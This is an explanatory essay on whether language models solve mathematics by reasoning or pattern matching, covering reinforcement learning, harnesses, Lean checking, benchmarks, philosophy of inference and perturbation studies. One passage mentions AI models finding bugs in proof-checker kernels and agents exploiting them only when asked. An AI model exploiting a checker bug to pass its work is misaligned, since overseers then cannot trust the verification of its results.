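# Mathematical reasoning or pattern matching in language models, and what expert mathematicians' observations can establish

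## How reasoning models solve mathematics problems and where they stand

A language model is a computer program that predicts text. Developers train it on an enormous body of writing, including textbooks, research papers and code. Its only task in training is to estimate p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), the probability that each possible token (a word or a fragment of one) comes next, given all the tokens before it. A training algorithm compares that estimate with the token that actually came next and adjusts the model's billions of internal numbers to make that token slightly more probable. To produce any text, including a proof, software picks a token according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the end and runs the model again on the lengthened text.

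A reasoning model is a language model further trained to write a long intermediate text, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, before its final answer. The technique began as a way of prompting ordinary language models. According to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, researchers found in 2022 that models made fewer mistakes on simple logic and arithmetic when the prompt included worked examples or just asked them to think step by step. In 2024, OpenAI's o1 became the first model trained to do this automatically.

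A model that must immediately give the last digit of 7²⁰²⁶ has to predict it from the question alone. A reasoning model might first write that the last digits of powers of 7 repeat in the cycle 7, 9, 3, 1, and that 2026 is 4 × 506 + 2. It might then conclude that the last digit is the second in the cycle, 9, and check that 7² = 49 agrees before answering. Each line it writes becomes part of the input from which it predicts the next token, so by the time it answers, the cycle and the remainder make 9 easy to predict. Experiments testing this intuitive account have given mixed results on whether the model really uses the written steps this way.

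Developers train models to write useful traces by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The model attempts each problem many times, a program compares each final answer with the known one, and training makes the successful traces more probable. In one common recipe, group relative policy optimisation, the model might write 16 traces for the problem above, four of which reach the correct answer, 9. Each success gets a reward of 1 and each failure 0, so the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Subtracting the average from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives successful traces a score of about +1.73 and failed ones about −0.58. Training then raises the probability of the tokens in the successful traces and lowers it for those in the failed ones.

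The physicist and mathematician Yang-Hui He lists this recipe among the causes of recent progress. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (He, 2026) describes it as a way for a system to grade its own intermediate steps, but a reward for the final answer alone does not grade those steps. A trace that makes two mistakes and still reaches 9 earns the same credit as a flawless one. The method is cheap because nobody has to mark the working, but this also means that a high score on final answers doesn't establish the quality of the working. Developers can add rewards for individual steps or require a proof in a form that a program can check line by line.

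### Bare models, harnesses and proof assistants

News reports credit results to "AI" or to a model's brand name, which hides large differences between the systems that produced them. In the simplest setup, a model with no other tools receives a problem and writes one reasoning trace and one answer. OpenAI says it disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture in May 2026 in roughly this way. When Quanta Magazine asked Sébastien Bubeck, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, whether anything outside the trace, such as a proof checker, had contributed, he seemed to find the question almost nonsensical.

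Many other systems use a harness, which is software that calls the model many times, checks its outputs and combines them. In *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* (2026), the mathematician Christina Pagel likens such systems to a research team and describes many attempts running in parallel while some agents (models that carry out a task over many steps) supervise others, compare progress and abandon dead ends. A harness can also pass work to ordinary programs. Pagel gives the example of finding the seventh digit of 23/145. An early chatbot would have guessed, with about a one-in-ten chance of being right, while a current system sends the problem to a calculator.

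Repeated attempts can make a system much more reliable than the model it uses. Suppose a model finds a correct proof in one attempt out of a hundred, and the attempts are independent. Over 500 attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or more than 99%. If the harness, the software around the model, can recognise a correct proof, the system will almost always find one, even though the model fails in about 99% of its attempts. Subbarao Kambhampati, an Arizona State University computer scientist and a prominent critic of claims about AI reasoning, told Quanta Magazine that this kind of software is one straightforward reason the best systems work. A theorem from such a system is therefore evidence about the whole search, and judging the model's contribution requires further information.

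The strictest way to check an attempted proof is with a proof assistant, a program that verifies every step of a proof written in a formal language. Most mathematicians who use one use Lean. Its shared library, Mathlib, holds nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions (Hales, 2026, *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*). Some AI systems work in Lean from the start. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, for example, searches for a chain of formal steps, which Lean checks. AlphaProof and a separate geometry program together scored 28 of 42 points on the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad problems, a silver-medal total. *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) points out that human experts first had to translate the problems into the systems' formal languages.

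Translation matters because Lean checks the formal statement it is given, which may differ from the intended one. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London gives an example in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), on his blog Xena. He writes two lines of Lean that appear to state Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n at least 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. Lean's natural numbers include zero, so a = b = c = 0 is a counterexample. The definition still compiles, although no proof of it would. A subtler mistake can produce a statement that is true and provable but different from the intended one.

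An expert can read two lines of Lean at a glance, but the formal statement of the Hodge conjecture that Buzzard discusses depends on over 10,000 lines of definitions outside Mathlib. He also found that for about 38 of the 290 results OpenAI released with Lean code in October 2026, the code did not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had never claimed that it did.

Lean could also be wrong, because it relies on its kernel, the small core program that accepts or rejects proofs. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, reports a spike in bugs found in the kernel and other checkers in 2026, as AI models became good at finding them. Running the same proof through several independently written checkers guards against such bugs, and some of these checkers now come with a formal proof of their own soundness. Breitner had not seen an AI agent try to exploit such a bug unless someone explicitly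 asked it to. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, noted on 20 November that nobody had needed to retract an AI result with a Lean certificate, while several without one had not held up.

Checking a formal proof does not require anyone to understand it. Volunteers certified the 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis in about a day, according to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, a 265-page guide written with AI help to make the argument readable, still relies on thirteen hypotheses that it does not prove outright.

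### Final answers, written proofs and open problems

Mathematical tests of AI set three sorts of task, and a success means something different on each.

Problems with a single final answer are the easiest to mark. Each problem in the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark run by the research organisation Epoch AI, has one exact number as its answer, typically too long to guess. He, who helped to write that tier, reports scores indistinguishable from zero in April 2025, about 10% that October and about 90% by the summer of 2026. A correct answer doesn't establish that the reasoning behind it is sound. In the example of 7²⁰²⁶, a trace that lists eight powers and assumes that the cycle in their last digits continues gets full marks. A proof would have to add that 7⁴ = 2401 ends in 1, so multiplying by it never changes the last digit.

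Tasks that demand a written proof expose that sort of gap, but someone competent has to read each proof. First Proof therefore sets ten problems at a time, while FrontierMath's lower tiers have hundreds. Google's Gemini had solved six of ten by September 2026, by He's tally. Jiang and colleagues note that First Proof judges correctness, exposition and attribution separately, so a correct proof can still do badly if it doesn't credit the people whose ideas it uses.

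A model cannot have memorised the solution to an open problem unless one already exists unnoticed in the literature. A correct solution is therefore much better evidence against simple copying than a benchmark score is, although the model may still have applied a familiar method to a new case. Selective reporting also weakens this evidence, because a company can announce the problems its model solved and leave out the rest. Fixed lists of problems guard against this. Burnham's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* presents 68 problems associated with Paul Erdős that systems must prove or disprove within a set budget. All are stated in Lean and were open as of August 2026.

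People easily take results on one kind of task as evidence about another. From the 90% score, He concludes that AI can solve a generic, well-defined research problem 90% of the time. His own figures for Epoch's separate list of open problems are lower, with ten of forty-nine solved by the autumn, five by AI alone and five by people working with it. Jiang and colleagues have the better rule, which is to treat benchmark accuracy and open research claims as different kinds of achievement rather than stages of a single progression.

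### What outsiders can read

Outsiders usually cannot read the strongest models' reasoning traces, the natural place to start in learning how a model reached its answer. OpenAI has not publicly revealed raw traces from its reasoning models since 2024, and Quanta Magazine reports that Google DeepMind and Anthropic have adopted the same policy. The public usually sees a summary instead. For the unit distance result, OpenAI released a rewritten summary that two human experts had produced with another OpenAI model, although Bubeck told the magazine that the company had released the chain of thought and that anyone could look at it.

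Summaries can omit false starts, fix loose wording and add connections missing from the original, so the flow a mathematician admires in a summary may come from the editing. Researchers can read and alter the raw traces of open models, but these models are often smaller, and every researcher the magazine interviewed accepted that negative findings about them may not apply to the newest commercial systems. The best evidence about traces therefore tends to come from different models than the most impressive theorems do.

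### Capability in December 2026

AI systems are now better than people at finding solutions to open mathematical problems. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) calls them "superhuman" at this, and recalls that a few years ago people mocked the same family of programs for failing to multiply numbers consistently. Pagel started from Wikipedia's list of famous open problems that have been solved and added three that it did not yet include. She counts about three solved per year from 2015 to 2025, none of them with AI, and thirteen in 2026, all with AI. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) counts 372 results that OpenAI released on 6 October. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. Formal checking has also become faster. Anthropic's agents took 11 days in September to write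 out a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, and by November they could do it in 30 hours, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*.

The amount of human help varies widely. Most of OpenAI's October results came from a single prompt, whereas Alpöge guided Claude for months, a contrast Torres (2026) notes in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*. AI systems are worse at proposing good problems than at solving them. In his survey of the year's results, He knew of no major conjecture that an AI had raised without human steering and that was clear and hard enough to occupy mathematicians. Unchecked proofs still contain errors, and OpenAI's October batch lost three papers, none with Lean code, to a sign mistake. The newest assessment, *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap* (Braverman, 4 December 2026), describes capability and adoption as still accelerating.

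Almost nobody in the debate denies that the results are correct. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* (2026), Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, calls the Riemann proof "truly, genuinely amazing" and argues that current AI could not have found it without Alpöge. Kambhampati also accepts the unit distance result, but disputes the explanation. His working hypothesis, he told Quanta Magazine, is that reasoning models perform "approximate retrieval" over their training data, which is between pattern matching and reasoning but nearer the former, and that the reasoning trace helps by making a suitable continuation more likely, regardless of what its sentences mean. Bubeck holds that the model reasons as a human would, and attributes one well-known set of negative findings to a training quirk in models that are now obsolete. Kambhampati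 and Bubeck would both expect correct proofs, so checking more proofs will not show which of them is right.

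## What "pattern matching" and "genuine reasoning" can mean

Kambhampati and Bubeck disagree partly about what words mean. People use "pattern matching" for at least four processes and "reasoning" for at least four achievements, and a system can do some of both at once.

The theorem that the first n odd numbers add up to n² helps to separate them. Four people asked for the sum of the first 50 odd numbers might all answer 2,500. One remembers the formula from school. Another recognises an arithmetic progression, a list of numbers that rises by a constant amount, and multiplies the number of terms by the average of the first and last: 50 × (1 + 99)/2. A third proves the formula by induction, which means checking the first case and then showing that each case leads to the next. If the first k odd numbers add up to k², adding the next one, 2k + 1, gives k² + 2k + 1 = (k + 1)². The fourth draws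 a square of k × k dots and adds an L-shaped border of 2k + 1 dots around two of its sides, which makes a square of side k + 1.

We can't tell from the answer 2,500 which of these happened. A written proof wouldn't settle it either, because many textbooks print this proof and a model may have reproduced it.

### Senses of "pattern matching"

The crudest kind of pattern matching is stored-solution retrieval, or reproducing a solution to the same problem from the training data. Finding a near-identical text in that data would be strong evidence of retrieval, while success on cases the data cannot have contained counts against it. *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs* (2023) describes a test of the second kind. The model was trained only on computer programs of length six or more and tested on programs of length one to ten, so it could not have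 looked up what a program had done by any of its first five steps. The experimenters found signs of retrieval in the model's internal activity, alongside information that it must have worked out from the meaning of the instructions, so a single model can evidently do both.

Template use is applying a known method to a familiar type of problem by filling in new details, as in summing the odd numbers from 1 to 99 with 50 × (1 + 99)/2. Mathematicians do this constantly. Because a template works with new numbers, changing the number of terms from 50 to 5,000 would not show whether a model is using one. A better test is a problem that seems to fit the template but doesn't. The odd primes begin 3, 5, 7, and the arithmetic-progression template gives n(n + 2) for the sum of the first n. This is correct for the first three sums, which are 3, 8 and 15. For four terms it gives 24, but the true sum is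 26, because the next odd prime is 11, not 9. A model that answers n(n + 2) has used the template without checking that it applies.

Kambhampati's "approximate retrieval" is a looser idea. *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (Kambhampati, 2024) calls language models "n-gram models on steroids". An n-gram model is a simple program that predicts the next word from the few words before it. Unlike a database, which returns a stored record exactly, a language model rebuilds a probable continuation word by word, and the result may match no single document. On this account, a model could write the induction proof above without having seen it, because thousands of other induction proofs contain the same phrases and algebra. Kambhampati told Quanta Magazine that models stitch together a plausible result, which something else can then verify. He compared the reasoning trace to mumbling to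 yourself to jog your memory.

If every correct proof counts as retrieval from somewhere in a vast memory, no proof could count against this hypothesis. Kambhampati proposes testing it by making retrieval less effective. Renaming all the objects in a planning puzzle, for example, leaves its logic unchanged but makes the text look unlike known puzzles. A sharp fall in success would support approximate retrieval, and little or no fall would count against it. He also allows that a system that guesses by shortcut can still be reasoning if it can establish from first principles that the guess is right. By that standard, a model has reasoned if it guesses n² and then proves the guess correct, provided that it didn't also retrieve the proof.

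A network may also have learned rules for choosing a valid next step. It matches a pattern in the text so far and writes something that follows from it, such as (k + 1)² after k² + 2k + 1. Such a rule works for any expression of that form, whether or not the expression was in the training data. Success on problems much longer than any in training would be evidence that a network uses such rules, while errors that depend on how common the particular numbers or names are would be evidence against it.

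### Senses of "reasoning"

Some people use "genuine reasoning" to mean only reliably correct results. Tal Linzen, a researcher at New York University and Google, told Quanta Magazine that he wants a system to apply an algorithm reliably, whether or not anyone calls that reasoning. Under this definition, the relevant evidence is the success rate on a wide sample of new problems, regardless of how the system gets its answers.

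Stepwise inference means reaching a conclusion through intermediate steps that follow from one another and that the conclusion depends on. A reader can check whether the steps follow, but not whether the answer depends on them, because a model might arrive at 2,500 immediately and only then write a correct induction proof. To test for dependence, researchers have to change or remove steps and see whether the answer changes.

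Philosophers have asked whether even this is enough. In an inference, one belief leads to another, but the thought of an exam can also lead to the thought of lunch without any inference. Paul Boghossian, in *What Is Inference?*, tried to capture the difference with what he calls the taking condition. Smithies, in *Inference Without the Taking Condition*, quotes it as requiring that a person who infers regards the premises as supporting the conclusion and draws the conclusion for that reason. Boghossian (2019), in *Inference, Agency, and Responsibility*, specifies that by inference he means a psychological transition, which may be a bad one, and not an argument in the sense of a set of premises and a conclusion. A reasoning trace is an argument in that sense, so a valid trace doesn't show that the model met the taking condition.

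The condition is controversial even when applied to people. Boghossian himself describes quick, effortless inferences, such as the one from last night's rain to wet streets, in which the thinker seems to have no separate thought that the premise supports the conclusion. Wright (2012) thinks philosophers should drop the condition. Smithies agrees that inference doesn't need it and argues that it cannot explain all the knowledge people ordinarily gain by inferring. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum, in *Inferential Transitions*, keep a weaker version. On their view, a mind implicitly takes its premises to support its conclusion whenever it moves between sentence-like representations under rules built into its architecture.

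A language model might meet that weaker version if rules learned in training count as built in and its internal states are the right kind of representations, though both conditions are open to dispute. Evidence for anything stronger has to be indirect. One useful observation is whether a model gives up a conclusion when its support is removed. For example, the false formula n² + 1 for the sum of the first n odd numbers passes the second half of the induction proof, since adding 2k + 1 to k² + 1 gives (k + 1)² + 1. Only the first case rules it out, because the first odd number is 1 and the formula gives 2. A thinker who takes both halves to support the conclusion should therefore reject an induction proof that omits the first case. A model that accepts such a proof is probably judging it by its form.

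Understanding requires more than a sound inference. Enayat (2026), in *Mathematics in the Age of the Reproduction of Intelligence*, points out that a proof can certify a result without making clear why it holds. The standard example is the four colour theorem, which Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved in 1976 using a computer to check more cases than any mathematician could realistically read. The induction proof for odd numbers is short, but it too mostly confirms a formula someone already had, while the dots show where the square comes from.

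Enayat also draws on the mathematician Yehuda Rav, who held that proofs matter for the methods and connections they contain as well as for the truth of the theorem. This suggests looking at what someone can do with a proof afterwards. A person who has understood the dots might try the same thing with a cube, adding a layer of small cubes to three of its faces each time. The layers contain 1, 7, 19 and 37 small cubes, which add up to 64, or 4³. Extending the picture this way without a prompt is evidence of understanding, and it is evidence against understanding if someone can recite the picture but not extend it. A model, however, may produce the extension because it has read about the cube.

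### Block's machine that looks everything up

Most of these tests measure behaviour. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block makes a famous argument that no amount of behaviour is enough to establish intelligence, by which he means having thought or reason. He argues against the view that intelligence is just the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anyone says.

1. People can type only a finite number of different conversations in an hour, because there are only so many strings of letters that they can type.
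2. A very large team could in principle list every such conversation in which one party always replies sensibly.
3. A simple machine could search the list for conversations that begin with everything typed so far, pick one and type its next sentence. It would then be able to reply sensibly to anything.
4. The machine only looks up replies that its programmers thought of. In Block's phrase, it has "the intelligence of a toaster".
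5. So the capacity to reply sensibly is not sufficient for intelligence. It also matters how the replies come about.

Block claims only that some ways of producing behaviour, such as looking up every reply, rule out intelligence. He imagines Martians whose minds work very differently from human ones and says that it would be chauvinism to call them unintelligent.

The argument depends most on the fourth premise. Block defends it with the case of a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other. His brilliant play reflects the grandmasters' intelligence rather than his own. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a later reply to Block, accepts that the machine lacks intelligence but holds that its linguistic behaviour shows this, not its inner workings.

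McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, goes further and questions whether Block's machine is unintelligent at all. Suppose someone writes a program that models a human mind, and an automatic tool converts it into a table by working out every reply in advance, so that no programmer thought of the replies. The table is an optimised version of the program, and McDermott argues that anyone who credits the program with mental states should credit the table with them too. Block would disagree, since he says his machine would be just as unintelligent if it had arisen by accident. They differ over whether to look for intelligence only in what happens after the question arrives, or also in whatever produced the table. Trained models raise a similar problem, because a great deal of computation happens during training, before anyone asks a question.

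The most common reply is that the table is impossibly big. Block himself estimated its size for an hour-long conversation of 100 sentences. He assumed 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences of twenty words, an admittedly arbitrary figure, which gives (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations, far more than the number of particles in the universe. Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, calculated how short a conversation could be and still require a table too large to store. He puts the storage capacity of the universe below 10²⁰⁰ bits. English carries about one bit of information per character, so there are roughly 2ᴸ different texts of L characters. This number passes 10²⁰⁰ when L is about 200 × 3.32, or roughly 670 characters, which people speak in under a minute.

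Block answers that he needs only a logically possible machine, because he is attacking a definition. Shieber grants this and asks what a test can establish in the actual universe. One good conversation establishes little, because a machine could have stored it. But suppose a judge picks 1,000 conversations at random and the machine does well in three-quarters of them. A machine that could handle fewer than half of all possible conversations would do that well about once in 10²⁷ attempts. A table covering half of all possible conversations would not fit in the universe, so the machine must be using something more compact. Descartes had a similar thought in the seventeenth century. In a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test*, he calls reason "a universal instrument" and says that a machine would need a separate arrangement of parts for each action.

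The same calculation applies to mathematics. There are about 10⁴⁰ pairs of twenty-digit numbers. A model with a trillion parameters of 16 bits each can store 1.6 × 10¹³ bits, far too few for a table of their sums. If it reliably adds random pairs without a calculator, it is not retrieving stored solutions. It may still be using a template, approximate retrieval or learned rules for the next step, because each of these covers many cases with little storage.

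### Small tables and written steps

Column addition shows how little storage a general method can need. To add 4,786 and 2,359, a schoolchild starts on the right and deals with one column at a time:

| Column | Digits | Carried in | Write | Carry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 6 and 9 | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| Tens | 8 and 5 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Hundreds | 7 and 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Thousands | 4 and 2 | 1 | 7 | 0 |

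The answer is 7,145. Each row is pure pattern matching, since it only requires looking up two digits and a carry to find what to write and what to carry. There are ten possibilities for each digit and two for the carry, so the complete table has 10 × 10 × 2 = 200 entries. With this table and somewhere to write the carry, a machine can add numbers of any length, including numbers that nobody has added before. Induction on the number of columns proves that the result is always correct.

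This procedure is an algorithm in which each step is pattern matching. A proof assistant such as Lean checks proofs in much the same way. That a language model matches patterns at each token therefore doesn't settle whether it reasons, at least in the sense of stepwise inference. That depends on which patterns it has learned and whether it carries the right information from one step to the next.

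Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, proved how far this idea extends. A transformer, the type of network in nearly all current language models, passes its input through the same number of layers before it produces each token, however long the problem is. Earlier work had shown that a transformer which answers immediately can solve only problems in the class TC⁰, those that circuits of fixed depth and reasonable size can solve. Complexity theorists believe, but have not proved, that this class leaves out ordinary sequential tasks, such as finding whether one-way roads lead from one town to another. According to Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, it was still open in August 2026 whether TC⁰ is smaller than P, the class of problems that a computer can solve in a number of steps polynomial in the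 input length n, such as n² or n³.

Written steps remove the limit. Let n be the length of the input and t(n) the number of tokens that the model may write before answering. Merrill and Sabharwal proved that some transformer can do in t(n) tokens whatever a Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape, can do in t(n) steps. In the other direction, a Turing machine can imitate the transformer in about n² + t(n)² steps, ignoring logarithmic factors. If t(n) can be any polynomial, the two results together mean that these transformers solve exactly the problems in P. The number of tokens matters a great deal. Allowing only about log n of them adds very little power, while about n tokens are enough to run any finite-state machine, a device that reads its input one symbol at a time and remembers only which of a few states it is in. Column addition is a device of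 this sort, with the carry as its state. (Addition is actually easy enough for a fixed-depth circuit, so it illustrates how written steps work and is not a problem that requires them.)

The proof for Turing machines works like column addition, but with a larger memory. For each step, a token records the machine's new state, the symbol it wrote and the direction it moved. To read the tape, the network adds up the past moves to get the machine's current position, finds the last time the machine was there, and looks up the symbol it wrote. A fixed rule then gives the next token. Retrieval is essential to this procedure, but the network retrieves from the steps it has already written rather than from its training data.

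The proof assumes that attention, the mechanism by which a transformer draws on earlier tokens, takes an exact average over the positions it selects, and that each position can draw only on the tokens before it, not on itself. It also assumes a slightly generalised form of the usual normalisation step and numerical precision that grows with the logarithm of the text's length. Some of these idealisations may not matter much. Kolaitis and Sengupta report a 2026 result that the softer kind of attention used in practice can also simulate any Turing machine, given unlimited steps and the same growing precision. But real models have a maximum text length, and "polynomially many" steps may be far more than anyone could run in practice.

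A more important limitation is that the theorem shows only that suitable settings of the network's internal numbers exist, not that training finds them. Merrill and Sabharwal acknowledge this, and add that the limits they prove do carry over to trained models, since training cannot teach a network something that no setting of its numbers would allow. Kolaitis and Sengupta describe relating such theorems to real trained models as a central challenge for the field. The theorem therefore refutes the claim that a program which only predicts the next token could never, even in principle, carry out a general algorithm, but it gives no reason to think that any particular model does so.

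### What Kambhampati, Mitchell and Bubeck are claiming

Bubeck told Quanta Magazine that OpenAI's model reasons as a human would, which is a claim about the process, and so at least about stepwise inference. He also said that discussing what the models can do is more productive than explaining it away, which makes reliable results the standard. New theorems support the second claim much better than the first.

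Kambhampati denies that the trace is a real chain of inferences. He thinks that, given how developers train models, describing the reasoning step by step before giving a solution is much harder for a model than guessing the solution, so he finds it implausible that models do it. He suspects that they mostly don't learn the algorithm and instead absorb enough examples of what the steps look like to imitate them, up to a limit he calls the inference horizon. His claim about difficulty looks wrong as a general point about computation, because a transformer of fixed depth probably can't guess the answers to inherently sequential problems in one pass but can solve them by writing out the steps. However, his argument is about training, which the theorem doesn't cover.

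One possible way to tell these apart is to test a model on longer and longer addition problems. If it has learned the rule for adding a column but makes an error in 1% of columns, it will get 0.99²⁰, or 82%, of twenty-column sums right and 37% of hundred-column sums, so its accuracy will fall smoothly with length. A model that imitates sums it has seen might do well up to the length of those sums and then fail abruptly. Real results are likely to be messier, since a model that has learned the rule can still apply it to the wrong digits in a long calculation.

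Melanie Mitchell, an AI researcher at the Santa Fe Institute, takes a position between the two. She told Quanta Magazine that reasoning traces improve accuracy, but that the text doesn't necessarily reflect what happens inside the model and much of it can be removed without loss. She does not think this always matters. AlphaFold, Google's program for predicting protein structure, relies on statistical associations that nobody fully understands, and it seems to work. She worries about systems that are right for the wrong reasons, because people will want to trust them in fields where checking an answer is harder than checking a proof.

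Mitchell has also drawn attention to a 1976 warning by Drew McDermott, who later wrote about Block's table. McDermott complained that AI researchers gave parts of their programs names such as "UNDERSTAND", which he called "wishful mnemonics", and then took the names as evidence of what those parts did. He suggested that a researcher call the main loop "G0034" instead and see whether anyone can still be convinced that it implements some part of understanding.

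"Chain of thought" and "thinking tokens" are modern examples of wishful mnemonics. So is "reasoning model", which describes how developers trained a model, not whether it infers anything. A 2026 position paper from Kambhampati's group similarly urges researchers to stop anthropomorphising the intermediate text. But "retrieval" can be a wishful mnemonic too. Anyone who says a model produced a new proof by retrieval should be able to say what it retrieved and how it got from that to the new proof.

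## Tests that change the problem to see whether the method survives

Anyone who can work out the price of 12 apples should also be able to work out the price of 17 pears. Critics of language models argue that a reasoner's success should not depend on surface features such as names, particular numbers or irrelevant details. They say that language models' success does depend on these features, and conclude that the models must be matching patterns. Researchers check for this dependence with perturbation tests, which alter a problem's wording, numbers or conditions and measure how performance changes.

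Altering problems also guards against contamination, the presence of test problems or their solutions in a model's training data. Unpublished research problems are a stronger guard, but they are scarce. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) reports a possible sign of contamination in the AIME, an American contest for strong high-school students. People did better on the 2025 contest than on the 2024 one, which suggests that it was easier, but the models did worse. The 2024 problems had been online for a year longer, so they were more likely to be in the training data.

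The claim about reasoners is too strong, because people make mistakes too. Cognitive scientists distinguish performance, how someone does on a test, from competence, the general ability the test is supposed to measure. The psychologist Chaz Firestone applied this distinction to comparisons between humans and machines in 2020, and Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) apply it to AI in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*. A student who has seen the answer key can perform well without competence, and a student who knows how to add can still get a 40-digit sum wrong by miscopying a digit.

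The argument is more defensible when it is based on why a model fails. Long calculations and ambiguous wording also cause mistakes in people who can reason. Failure is much better evidence of pattern matching if it happens because a problem is unfamiliar, even though the model solves others that are at least as long and hard.

### New names, new numbers and irrelevant details

The best-known perturbation test is now mostly of historical interest. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) took 100 questions from GSM8K, a popular set of school word problems that need only basic arithmetic. They turned each question into a template with changeable names and numbers and generated 50 versions of each. They then tested 25 models on the resulting 50 sets of 100 questions, all solvable by the same steps as the originals.

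Scores varied from test to test, by more than 12 percentage points for Gemma2-9B and about 15 for Phi-3.5-mini, two small open models. Mirzadeh and colleagues wrote that they would not expect this from a schoolchild who understood the mathematics. But they had no schoolchildren to compare with, and chance alone can produce a spread of this size. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of answering any question correctly, whatever the names and numbers. Its scores on tests of 100 questions will have a standard deviation of √(0.8 × 0.2/100), or 4 points, and the best and worst of 50 tests will typically be about 18 points apart. The spread therefore doesn't show that the names and numbers cause the models' mistakes.

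The averages are better evidence. Of the 25 models, 21 scored higher on the original questions than they typically did on altered ones, and changing numbers lowered scores more than changing names did. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest contamination as one explanation. New numbers could also make the arithmetic slightly harder, although the researchers kept them in similar ranges and checked that the models could handle them. GPT-4o, one of the strongest models tested, showed a negligible drop, so retrieving stored solutions can't explain much of its score, though using templates could.

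The largest drops in accuracy came from adding a detail that looked relevant but wasn't. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. He has 44 + 58 + 88 = 190 kiwis. OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five small ones and got 185. Such details cut accuracy by up to 65%, and even showing the models eight worked versions of the same question without the extra detail didn't generally restore it.

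These errors look as if the models applied a template without checking whether it fit, since "but five of them" often comes before a subtraction. A more charitable explanation is that the models sensibly assumed the small kiwis mattered, because school problems rarely mention a number for no reason. When children are told that a ship carries 26 sheep and 10 goats and asked how old the captain is, many make the same assumption and answer 36.

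Apple, where most of the researchers worked, did not release the questions with irrelevant details, so a re-run in March 2026 used new ones written by Claude Opus 4.6. Scores again fell sharply on the full set. GPT-5.5 checked 945 of the questions and classified the added detail as irrelevant in only 117. In one rejected question, the added detail was that a later review had reclassified three of a basketball player's three-point shots as two-pointers, which could well change the total. On the 117 accepted questions, GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 lost at most two points, a drop small enough to be due to chance.

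This re-run also has a weakness, because a model asked to remove ambiguous questions will tend to remove the ones that confuse models. A second model kept 36% of the questions, compared with 12% for the first. But the effect disappeared with both sets of questions, even for the version of GPT-4o that was current in 2024. Much of the original drop therefore probably came from how models interpret an odd sentence, not from whether they can do the arithmetic.

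### Changes that call for a different method

A stricter test makes a small change that defeats the original method. Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *MATH-Perturb*, started from 279 of the hardest problems in MATH, a collection from American school competitions. Twelve mathematically trained PhD students wrote two altered versions of each. The original method still worked for one version but not for the other, although both looked very similar to the original. Four of the 18 models scored as follows:

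| Model | Original | Same method works | Different method needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3% | 95.0% | 78.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5% | 91.0% | 78.1% |
| GPT-4o | 67.0% | 62.0% | 39.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.6% | 31.5% | 10.0% |

The results also include a clear case of a model relying on training problems. MATH has one part for training models and another for testing them. MetaMath-13B, a small model specialised in mathematics, solved 32% of the original problems from the training part but only 5% of those from the test part. When the problems' details were changed, even in ways that left the method the same, it solved 7% and 8% respectively. o1-mini showed no such gap, solving 94% of the problems from the training part and 95% of those from the test part.

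The fall in the last column is harder to interpret because those versions involve more difficult mathematics. A person who reasons well would probably score lower on them too. The models' mistakes are more informative than their scores. In one original problem, ten people sit around a table and three of them, chosen at random, give presentations. The probability that the three sit in consecutive seats is 10/120, or 1/12. In the altered version, the three present in a set order, and the problem is to find the probability that the second presenter sits next to both the first and the third. There are 10 × 9 × 8 = 720 ways to choose the presenters in order. The second can be any of the ten people, and the two neighbours can go in either order, so 20 of the 720 ways qualify and the probability is 1/36.

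Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes reduced the new problem to the old one and answered 1/12. Over 20 attempts, it got the right answer half the time, and this mistake caused 30% of its wrong answers. It evidently could solve the problem, but sometimes used a familiar solution that didn't fit. Huang and colleagues also examined 20 of o1-mini's errors on hard versions of problems that it could solve in an easier form, and attributed 40% of them to memorised methods. Such errors made up about a fifth of its answers or slightly more, so those attributed to memorised methods affected roughly one hard problem in twelve. This is a real weakness, but it can't explain the 78% that o1-mini got right.

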